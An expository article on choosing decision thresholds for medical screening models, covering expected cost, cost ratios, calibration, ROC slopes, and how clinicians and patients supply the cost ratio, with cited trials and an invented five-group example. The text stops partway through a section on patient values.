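# Expected cost curves and decision thresholds in medical screening models

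## Risk scores, thresholds and the two errors of a screening model

In medical screening, a decision threshold is the risk score at or above which a person goes on to further tests. An expected cost curve plots the average harm from a model's errors against how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. It helps in choosing a threshold and comparing models. The subject draws on medical statistics and machine learning, which often use different names for the same thing.

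Screening is the search for disease in people who have no symptoms, and most of those who attend are healthy. In England, 2.15 million women attended breast screening in 2024/25, and the programme found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women (NHS England, 2026). A screening model is a formula or software that helps to find the few people who have the disease. It takes facts about a person, such as age, blood results or an X-ray image, and returns a risk score.

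### From a score to a decision

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a person has the disease or will develop it within a stated period. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) sets out a rule in which doctors intervene if the predicted risk is at or above a threshold, t, and otherwise do not. This rule is fairly crude because it ignores how far the risk is from t. If t is 30%, doctors intervene for a woman at 31% but not for one at 29%, and the woman at 31% gets the same treatment as one at 90%.

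Estimating a risk and acting on it are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares them to predicting how likely rain is and deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster can estimate the chance of rain from data, but the decision to take an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet.

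What happens after a model flags a patient varies widely. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A test sold in the United States groups women by their five-year risk of breast cancer, with cutoffs at 1.7% and 3%; Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who points out that nobody yet knows whether the improved prediction benefits patients.

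A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, did test what happens after a woman is flagged. Software scored women whose mammograms had come back clear, and 1,315 women with high scores then either had an MRI scan or did not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results over 27 months. "Early detection failure" meant an interval cancer (one that surfaces between screening rounds), an invasive tumour over 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes. It occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the scan and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. This is strong evidence that the scan brings diagnosis forward for women above the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place, because the trial compared high-scoring women only with one another.

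Some scores are not probabilities. Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, grades each examination from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of it on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of the examinations that the newer version graded 10, 5.5% had a cancer found at screening, so a 10 means roughly "in the top tenth", not "certain to have cancer". Of 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to grade 10 under the newer version and 11 dropped below it. A clinic that refers every 10 would therefore refer a somewhat different set of women after updating the software, even with the same threshold.

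### The four outcomes

Once a threshold is set, each person falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a person with the disease whom the model flags, and a false positive is a healthy person whom it flags. A false negative, or missed case, is a person with the disease whom it does not flag. A true negative is a healthy person whom it does not flag.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give real counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their 894 patients already had a tumour, so this is diagnosis and not screening, but the bookkeeping is identical. At a threshold of 10% the counts were:

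| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged (under 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Two rates summarise such a table, one for each column. The true-positive rate is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Doctors call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Medical papers more often report its complement, specificity, here 64%.

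A model's sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. In another set of ADNEX patients, Wynants and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 6% to 50% lowered the model's sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its specificity from 61% to 90%. A paper that reports a model's sensitivity without the threshold is therefore incomplete.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Improving the model, or the way people use it, can reduce one error without increasing the other, as in the MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

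The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person.

### Prevalence and calibration

Prevalence, written π, is the share of people screened who have the disease. It was 49% among the ADNEX patients. In English breast screening it is probably a little above the 9 per 1,000 that the programme detects, because screening misses some cancers. When prevalence is that low, even a small false-positive rate produces more false positives than true positives, because most of the people screened are healthy. About 4% of women screened in England are recalled for further tests, and roughly 77% of those recalled do not have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals'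 experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. About 65,000 women a year therefore receive a false-positive result.

A model is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of people scored 10% have the disease. A model can rank people well without being calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the ROC curve unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. Miscalibration in real models is less extreme. Among the 894 patients, there were 23% more malignant tumours than expected from the scores, so a threshold of 10% on the score may not correspond to a 10% risk of malignancy.

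### What "cost" means

"Cost" here usually means harm of any kind, not only money, and Van Calster and colleagues use it in this sense. The false-negative cost, C_FN, is how much worse it is to miss a person with the disease than to flag that person. The false-positive cost, C_FP, is how much worse it is to flag a healthy person than not to flag them.

The harm of a missed case is mostly delayed diagnosis. Kam, Guillaume and colleagues (2026), in *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, reviewed 26 European studies and found better survival for cancers detected by screening than for interval cancers or cancers in women who had not attended. In one Finnish study, ten-year survival was 90% for the cancers detected by screening and 70% for the rest. Some of that gap comes from bias. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis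 lengthens it even if the woman dies on the same day, and screening tends to detect slower-growing tumours. The Finnish study adjusted for neither effect, so the difference of 20 percentage points probably overstates the harm of the delay.

A false alarm begins with a recall, which can mean more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and a needle biopsy. Anxiety about breast cancer may persist for up to three years afterwards. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that open surgical biopsy leads to infection in 4–6% of cases and a haematoma (a pool of blood under the skin) in 2–10%. It also cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women returned for their next screen after a correct all-clear, but only 61% did after a false alarm that led to short-interval follow-up. A false alarm may therefore contribute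 to a missed case later, and a full account of C_FP would have to include that.

The rate of these false alarms varies widely by country. About 11% of American women get one from a single mammogram, compared with about 2.5% in Europe, according to *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*. Wang and colleagues argue that programme rules, such as the criteria for recall, affect the rate more than the imaging technology does. If they are right, much of the gap between the US and Europe comes from different thresholds.

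### An invented example

The calculations below avoid the complications of real data by using an invented population of 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2%) have the disease. This prevalence is roughly twice the detection rate in English breast screening. An invented model sorts these people into five groups, and its scores are perfectly calibrated by construction.

| Group | People | Risk score | With the disease | Healthy |
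|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| B | 400 | 15% | 60 | 340 |
| C | 500 | 8% | 40 | 460 |
| D | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 1,455 |
| E | 7,500 | 0.2% | 15 | 7,485 |

Five groups allow six possible cut-offs, including flagging no one and flagging everyone, neither of which needs a model. All thresholds between the same two neighbouring scores flag the same groups. For instance, thresholds of 10% and 14% both flag only groups A and B.

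| Who gets flagged | Threshold t | True positives | False positives | Missed cases | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | above 40% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| A | above 15%, up to 40% | 40 | 60 | 160 | 20% | 0.6% |
| A–B | above 8%, up to 15% | 100 | 400 | 100 | 50% | 4.1% |
| A–C | above 3%, up to 8% | 140 | 860 | 60 | 70% | 8.8% |
| A–D | above 0.2%, up to 3% | 185 | 2,315 | 15 | 92.5% | 23.6% |
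| Everyone | 0.2% or lower | 200 | 9,800 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

### Why 0.5 is a value judgement

By default, a model fitted with scikit-learn uses a cut-off of 0.5 to give yes-or-no answers. The manual describes such fixed rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the invented population, nobody scores above 40%, so the model would flag no one and miss all 200 cases.

It would also classify 98% of the people correctly, which is the highest accuracy of any row in the table. Flagging group A would remove 40 missed cases but add 60 false alarms, raising the total number of errors from 200 to 220. The problem with comparing these totals is that it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A threshold of 0.5 makes the same assumption, because for a calibrated model it is the best cut-off only if C_FN and C_FP are equal. Anyone who keeps the default has accepted that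 assumption, probably without noticing.

Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept if asked directly. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed case may end in death and a false alarm may lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them; the exception was the conference on health.

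Medical papers still use a threshold of 0.5, sometimes with a warning. *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning* uses it only as a common standard for comparing several models, and leaves the clinical threshold to depend on the consequences of each error. Thresholds in clinical guidelines can be far lower. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, mention an American guideline under which doctors should consider a preventive drug once a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%.

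That figure belongs to one drug and one disease, so it does not automatically apply to another programme. In the invented population, lowering the cut-off from A–B to A–C finds 40 more cases and causes 460 more false alarms. People will disagree about whether that is worthwhile, depending on how they weigh a late diagnosis against a frightening recall. Where should the cut-off lie for a given view of how bad each error is, and how can a reader see what happens if that view changes?

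## Expected cost at each threshold and the threshold that minimises it

The total harm at a threshold is the number of missed cases times the harm of a missed case, plus the number of false alarms times the harm of a false alarm. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total. The two harm values need to be set carefully, because correct decisions can cause harm too.

### From four outcome costs to two

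Wynants and colleagues assign a cost to each of the four outcomes for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, measured as the percentage of women who die or fall severely ill. A missed cancer has a cost of 95, because the diagnosis comes late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist may operate instead of a cancer specialist. A detected cancer has a cost of 15, because some women die despite early detection, and surgery and chemotherapy are themselves harmful. Operating on a benign tumour has a cost of 5, for complications such as blood clots and bowel obstruction. Leaving a benign tumour alone has a cost of 0, because the woman has only had an ultrasound scan.

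A better threshold cannot save the whole 95. Had the model caught the cancer, a cost of 15 would have remained, so the decision to flag or not to flag is worth 80. The two costs defined earlier are therefore differences:

C_FN = cost of a miss − cost of a hit = 95 − 15 = 80

C_FP = cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct dismissal = 5 − 0 = 5

Notation varies here. Wynants and colleagues write C_FN for the 95 and call the 80 the benefit of a true positive.

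C_FN depends on the cost of a hit as well as the cost of a miss. Suppose treatment worked badly, so that a caught cancer cost 85 instead of 15. The disease would be just as deadly, but C_FN would shrink to 10, and a miss would be only twice as bad as a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires both cost differences to be positive and works out what happens when one is not. The best policy would be to flag everyone if flagging healthy people did no harm, or no one if catching the disease did no good, so neither case would need a model.

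Some authors count benefits instead of costs, which doesn't change the best threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two equivalent tables. In one, a hit is worth 4, a correct dismissal is worth 1 and errors are worth nothing. In the other, a miss costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. In both, a correct decision is better than an error by 4 for someone with the condition and by 1 for someone without it.

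Elkan prefers benefits to costs because people easily measure different costs from different baselines. His example is a well-known set of German loan records, published with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same, but here they cost 0 and 1. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four types with a bank that has four customers who all repay. The first loses 4 and the second gains 4, a difference of 8, but the published costs give a difference of 6.

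The mistake doesn't affect the best threshold for lending, because the differences are 5 and 1 with or without the correction to the table. It does affect comparisons between groups with different shares of good and bad customers. In screening, too, two differences are enough to rank thresholds within one population, but they leave out the harm that even a perfect model could not prevent, so we can't use them to judge which of two populations suffers more from the disease.

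### Adding up the cost of each cut-off

The average cost per person screened, beyond what a perfect model would leave, is

expected cost = C_FN × π × (1 − TPR) + C_FP × (1 − π) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates at the chosen threshold. The first term is the share of people who have the disease and whom the model misses, multiplied by the cost of a miss. The second does the same for healthy people whom it flags. Millard and colleagues use this formula, and so do Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a computer-science paper that grew out of problems such as fraud detection.

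In the invented population of 10,000, prevalence is 2%. If one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms (R = 9), then C_FN is 9 and C_FP is 1, measured in false alarms. The cut-off that flags groups A and B misses half of the cases and flags 4.08% of the healthy people, so the expected cost per person is 9 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.98 × 0.0408, or 0.13. The total for the population is 1,300 false-alarm units. A quicker way to calculate this total is R × missed cases + false positives, which here is 9 × 100 + 400.

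The table gives this total for every cut-off at four cost ratios, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Groups flagged | Missed cases | False positives | R = 1 | R = 9 | R = 19 | R = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 200 | 0 | **200** | 1,800 | 3,800 | 9,800 |
| A | 160 | 60 | 220 | 1,500 | 3,100 | 7,900 |
| A–B | 100 | 400 | 500 | **1,300** | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| A–C | 60 | 860 | 920 | 1,400 | **2,000** | 3,800 |
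| A–D | 15 | 2,315 | 2,330 | 2,450 | 2,600 | **3,050** |
| Everyone | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

As R rises, missed cases count for more and the best cut-off moves down the table. At R = 1 the total is the number of errors, and flagging no one gives the lowest total. The best choice is A–B at R = 9, A–C at R = 19 and A–D at R = 49.

Choosing a threshold near the best one raises expected cost only slightly. At R = 9, flagging A–C costs 1,400, about 8% more than flagging A–B. A programme that badly misjudged the ratio would incur a much higher cost. If it flagged A–B because it believed R was 9, but R was really 49, its cost would be 5,300, which is 74% above the minimum of 3,050.

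Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, did a similar exercise with artificial error curves and found that the overall risk could rise by up to 196% when the ratio changed by a factor of ten. They also looked at 30 papers on medical classifiers from the year to November 2022, most of which had not weighted the two errors by their consequences.

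### The threshold for one person

Six totals are easy to compare, but a model with continuous scores may have thousands of possible cut-offs. It is quicker to consider one person at a time, which requires no totals.

Take a person whose calibrated score is p. If the model doesn't flag this person, there is a probability p that it has missed a case, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. If it does flag the person, there is a probability 1 − p that it has raised a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is at least as good when

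p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_FN + C_FP) ≥ C_FP, so the threshold is

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + R)

Flores and colleagues state as a theorem that, for a calibrated model, the threshold that minimises expected cost equals the normalised false-positive cost, c.

At R = 9 the threshold is 10%. A person in group B has a 15% risk, so not flagging them costs 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and flagging them costs 0.85. A person in group C has an 8% risk, so not flagging them costs 0.72 and flagging them costs 0.92. The rule therefore flags B but not C, which matches the result from the totals. The two methods must agree when flagging one person has no effect on anyone else, because the total is then the sum of the costs for each person. This condition fails in a hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds, and Flores and colleagues treat such cases separately.

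Under this rule the model will flag many people who are probably healthy. This can be the right decision, just as, in Elkan's example, a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

R is the acceptable number of false alarms per extra case found when the last group is added, not the average over everyone flagged. Suppose the limit is 9. Flagging groups A–C produces 860 false alarms and finds 140 cases, an average of about 6 false alarms per case, which is under the limit. The average is low because groups A and B account for 100 of the cases but only 400 of the false alarms. Adding group C produces 460 more false alarms and finds 40 more cases, or 11.5 false alarms per extra case, which is over the limit.

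### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The next table converts some common ratios into thresholds and adds the best cut-off in the invented population.

| Cost ratio R | Normalised cost c | Threshold t | Best cut-off | Cost in false-alarm units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | No one | 200 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 33.3% | A | 380 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 16.7% | A | 860 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10% | A–B | 1,300 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 5% | A–C | 2,000 |
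| 49 | 0.02 | 2% | A–D | 3,050 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% | A–D | 3,800 |

Raising R from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold by nearly 17 percentage points, while raising it from 49 to 99 lowers it by only one. In screening, though, even that one-point change can affect a great many people, since most of those screened have very low risks.

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, call the threshold a one-to-one function of this ratio, which they regard as subjective and expect to differ between clinicians and between patients.

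Because the relationship between ratio and threshold is one-to-one, a threshold can also be converted back into a ratio. *The continuous net benefit* (2024), which uses statin prescription as its example, points out that a known optimal threshold tells us something about the values behind it. The American guideline mentioned earlier, with its 1.66% threshold for a preventive breast cancer drug, corresponds to a ratio of about 59. Its threshold would be the best one if a missed case were about 59 times as bad as needless treatment, though the guideline committee's members did not necessarily hold that view.

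### The ovarian tumour example

For ADNEX, the costs of 80 and 5 give R = 16 and a threshold of 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Wynants and colleagues also report the model's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds in a dataset where 41% of the tumours were malignant. Putting those figures into the expected-cost formula gives the number of women per 100 who die or fall severely ill because of the model's errors.

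| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected cost per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 2.9 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 8.2 |

The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.9 is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 1.8 and 4.4 is not. Setting ADNEX's threshold at 31% misclassifies the fewest women in this dataset, but in this case its expected cost is higher than that of abandoning the model and sending every woman for surgery, which is in effect what a threshold of 0.1% does.

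These results depend on the four cost estimates, and the 5 for a false alarm is the easiest to dispute. It covers only complications of surgery. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives also delay treatment for women who need it. If these delays doubled the cost to 10, the ratio would fall to 8 and the threshold would rise to 11%.

### Ranges of ratios that share a cut-off

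Every change in R moves the best threshold past somebody's score when scores are continuous, but often leaves it unchanged when scores are grouped. The invented population has only five scores, so its best threshold changes only when R passes one of five values.

Each value is the number of healthy people per case in a group. Group A has 60 healthy people and 40 cases, so flagging it causes 1.5 false alarms for each case found and is worthwhile once R reaches 1.5. The corresponding figures are 5.7 for group B, 11.5 for C, 32.3 for D and 499 for E. The best policy is therefore to flag no one when R is below 1.5, only A from 1.5 to 5.7, A and B from 5.7 to 11.5, A to C from 11.5 to 32.3, A to D from 32.3 to 499, and everyone above 499.

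This helps when people cannot agree on a single ratio. Suppose a screening committee agrees only that R is between 9 and 19. The threshold is then between 5% and 10%. Groups A and B are above that interval and D and E are below it, so the disagreement affects only the 500 people in group C. If the committee's range were 12 to 30, the threshold would be between 3.2% and 7.7%. No group has a score in that interval, so every member would choose the same cut-off, A–C, even if they still disagreed about R.

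Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, calculates the threshold for giving anticoagulants to a patient with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg. In the short term, 10% of patients with a clot die without the drug and 2% die with it. Among patients without a clot, the drug causes fatal bleeding in 1%, and those left untreated face no risk. Treatment therefore lowers mortality by 8 percentage points in patients with a clot and raises it by 1 point in those without, so R = 8 and the threshold is 1/9, or 11%.

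Habbema then supposes that the doctor is unsure of the ratio but confident that it lies between 5 and 15, which puts the threshold between about 6% and 17% (Habbema rounds the upper figure down to 16%). The analysis clearly favours no treatment below that range and treatment above it. Within the range, the doctor has to consider factors other than short-term mortality.

The interval can be too wide to help much. For ovarian surgery, Wynants and colleagues suggest that a very cautious person might choose a threshold as low as 1%, and that the upper limit would seldom exceed 50%, because a missed case is generally worse than a false alarm. Across that interval, a missed case ranges from 99 times as bad as a false alarm to equally bad. In the invented population, this would settle the decision only for group E, though that group contains 7,500 of the 10,000 people.

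### Prevalence and the slope of the ROC curve

Prevalence appears in the formula for expected cost but not in the formula for the threshold, because a calibrated score already reflects it. If the disease were rarer, people with the same test results would get lower scores, and fewer of them would reach the threshold.

A point on the ROC curve carries no such information, because neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate depends on how many people are ill. To choose the best point, one has to put prevalence back in. Moving up the curve finds more cases, which saves C_FN × π for each unit of true-positive rate, and it flags more healthy people, which costs C_FP × (1 − π) for each unit of false-positive rate. The two balance where the curve's slope is

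slope = (1 − π) / (π × R)

Provost and Fawcett call a line with this slope an iso-performance line, because all the points on it have the same expected cost. The best cut-off lies on the highest such line that touches the curve. In their example, healthy cases outnumber diseased ones five to one, so the slope is 5 if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5, which puts the best cut-off much further up the curve.

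In the invented population, (1 − π)/π is 49, so at R = 9 the break-even slope is 49/9, or about 5.4. The ROC curve has a slope of 8.6 between the cut-offs A and A–B, and of 4.3 between A–B and A–C. Moving the cut-off from A to A–B therefore lowers the expected cost, and moving it on to A–C raises the cost again, which agrees with the table of totals.

If prevalence falls to 1% while the model's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, the required slope becomes 99/9, or 11, and the best cut-off moves back to A. The probability rule gives the same answer, because the risk in group B falls from 15% to about 8%, which is below the unchanged threshold of 10%.

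Some papers combine prevalence and costs in one number, and their scales are easy to confuse with the one used here. *Partial VOROS* (2025) uses t for the share of total possible cost that comes from false positives, C_FP × (1 − π) / [C_FP × (1 − π) + C_FN × π]. With R = 9 and a prevalence of 2%, this t is 0.84, although the probability threshold is 0.10. *Partial VOROS* warns that its t is not comparable across datasets with different prevalence. Haimerl and Reich's "risk ratio", C_FN × π / [C_FP × (1 − π)], also combines the two. It equals 1 in the invented population when R is 49, so a risk ratio of 1 does not mean that the two errors are equally bad.

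Many medical researchers choose the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This method involves a hidden value judgement, because the index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and that cut-off is best only if R = (1 − π)/π. In the invented population, maximising the index leads to A–D, as though a missed case were as bad as 49 false alarms.

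Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that the cost ratio implied by the index depends on how common the disease is. The index weights one missed case the same as three false alarms at a prevalence of 25%, but only a third as much as one false alarm at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would consider a missed lung cancer less serious in a man than in a woman because the disease is more common in men.

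Smits allows that the index can suit a health system. When a disease is rare, a first test usually leads to nothing worse than a visit to the doctor, so a high ratio may be about right. Even then, the ratio comes from the prevalence rather than a judgement of the harms, and a programme that wants R = 49 can state that ratio explicitly.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than its use in medicine. Flores and colleagues take their cost model from a 1922 paper by Ångström, in which protection costs an amount C and a bad event without protection costs a larger amount L. Protection is worth taking when the probability of the event is at least C/L. This is the same rule as in the umbrella decision. C_FP is C, and C_FN is L − C because protection costs C even when the event occurs, so t is C/L.

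Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in 1975, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original argument. The benefit B is the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and the harm H is the difference it makes to a patient without it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B/H is the cost ratio R.

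*Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* (McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein, 1975) appeared in the same journal on July 31. It starts from the test and uses decision theory to choose a cut-off on a continuous scale. Smits credits it with the ROC slope.

Pauker and Kassirer's model is deliberately narrow. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi listed its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999): the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the benefit and harm of treatment are finite. They thought the main difficulty was applying the model, because people have a poor grasp of probabilities and struggle to measure how much they value an outcome.

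Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from those seen in practice. They attribute some of the gap to double counting, which occurs when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 15% of such patients will have another clot, that a drug prevents 80% of clots, and that its side effects are as bad as a 1% chance of a clot. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a clot exceeds 0.01/0.8, or 1.25%. Someone who also multiplied the benefit by the 15% risk would get a threshold of 0.01/(0.8 × 0.15), or 8.3%, and would withhold the drug from many people who should have it. This counts the same risk twice, once as the probability and once as part of the cost. The mistake is easier to make with screening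 models that predict a future event than with those that detect a disease already present.

In machine learning, the usual reference is Elkan's 2001 paper, which derives the same threshold from a table of four costs. Elkan wrote for people whose software assumed a threshold of 0.5 and who worked around this by changing the training data. He shows, with a proof, how to do this correctly. For a threshold of 10%, one keeps only a ninth of the healthy cases and retrains the model, so that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 10%.

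Elkan gives this recipe but advises against using it, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on the models that standard methods produce. He recommends training on the original data and then applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities. This also lets a screening programme move the threshold without training a new model if the cost ratio is revised.

### When a flag leads to another test

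Pauker and Kassirer's first paper was about treatment, but a screening model usually sends people for more tests. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, covers that case with two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and in between test first and use the result to decide.

In Habbema's example, a patient has a suspected clot, and an X-ray of the veins would settle the diagnosis but carries a 0.2% risk of death. For a patient without a clot, the X-ray adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of death. For a patient with one, it lowers that risk from 10% to about 2.2%, a reduction of 7.8 points. The benefit is 39 times the harm, so the X-ray is worth doing once the probability of a clot reaches 2.5%. Treating without an X-ray becomes the better choice at 80%, where the risk of the X-ray equals the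 risk of giving the drug to someone who does not need it.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) applies the same scheme to software that predicts heart failure. The software answers "no" when the risk is below 5% and "yes" when it is 80% or more, and refers everyone in between to a human reviewer. These thresholds imply that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so without the reviewer the single threshold would be 20%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer were fallible, review would be less useful and the software would refer a narrower range of cases.

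In the clot example, the threshold for giving the drug was 11% and the threshold for the X-ray was 2.5%, for the same patient and the same disease. The harm of leaving a clot untreated was the same in both cases, but a false alarm that leads to an X-ray is much less harmful than one that leads to weeks of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The cost ratio therefore depends on the next step, so a screening programme that replaces a biopsy with a scan as its follow-up test needs to recalculate its threshold.

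## Where the cost ratio comes from in screening

Someone has to supply the cost ratio, because a dataset of risk scores and diagnoses does not contain it. Researchers have estimated it by asking doctors or patients, working backwards from what radiologists do, and adding up effects on health. Their estimates range from 1.5 to over 4,000, because they studied different decisions and used different methods.

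### Asking clinicians

The cost ratio usually comes from asking how many people a doctor would test to find one case. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, illustrate this with prostate biopsy. Doctors often refer men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, although most of these men have either no cancer or a low-grade tumour that needs no treatment. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer accepts nine needless ones, so R is 9 and the threshold is 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* calls the 10 a "number-needed-to-test". This number includes the man with cancer, so it is always one more than R.

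The urologist in their example also gives a reasonable range around the 10% threshold. Some colleagues might biopsy at a 6% or 7% risk of cancer, but nobody should do so below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. Older patients, or those who dislike medical procedures, might want a threshold of 15%, and few would refuse a biopsy above 20%. The cost ratios therefore range from 19 at a 5% threshold to 4 at 20%. The infection argument compares two probabilities without comparing the harms, so it works only if an infection is about as bad as a delayed cancer diagnosis. If an infection were a tenth as bad, the argument would justify a threshold of only about 0.4%.

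For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. A clinician using the 5% threshold accepts 19 needless operations for each cancer treated properly (R = 19), while one using 40% accepts three for every two cancers (R = 1.5). In the invented population of five risk groups, no threshold in that range would flag groups D and E, but the decision for A, B and C would depend on the threshold chosen.

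Two questions that should give the same cost ratio can give very different ones. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* describes a survey of Dutch GPs about acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. When asked what risk of missing it they would accept in a patient without typical symptoms, 37% of GPs chose 0.5–1%, which implies a ratio between 99 and 199, and another 34% chose a lower risk. But when asked how many unnecessary referrals they would accept per true case, their most common answer was 10 to 25. They may have been thinking of the average across all their referrals instead of the lowest-risk patient they would refer.

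Doctors also have lasting differences in how readily they refer patients. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, gave 200 British GPs descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer, first without and then with an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The GPs left their referral decisions unchanged 75% of the time. Those who thought missing a cancer was much worse than over-referring were more likely to refer, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken this effect. In two earlier studies by the same group, GPs who were inclined to refer for one type of cancer were also inclined to refer for another about a year later. British guidance uses a referral threshold of 3%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of about 32, but individual GPs evidently apply their own thresholds.

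*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* suggests asking a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, the regret they would feel after failing to give necessary treatment and after giving unnecessary treatment. Dividing the first rating by the second gives R. If the ratings are whole numbers, R cannot exceed 100, but several estimates for cancer screening are higher.

### Asking patients

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on CT colonography with 75 patients and 50 health professionals. CT colonography is a scan of the bowel for cancers and polyps (growths that can become cancerous). A false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel.

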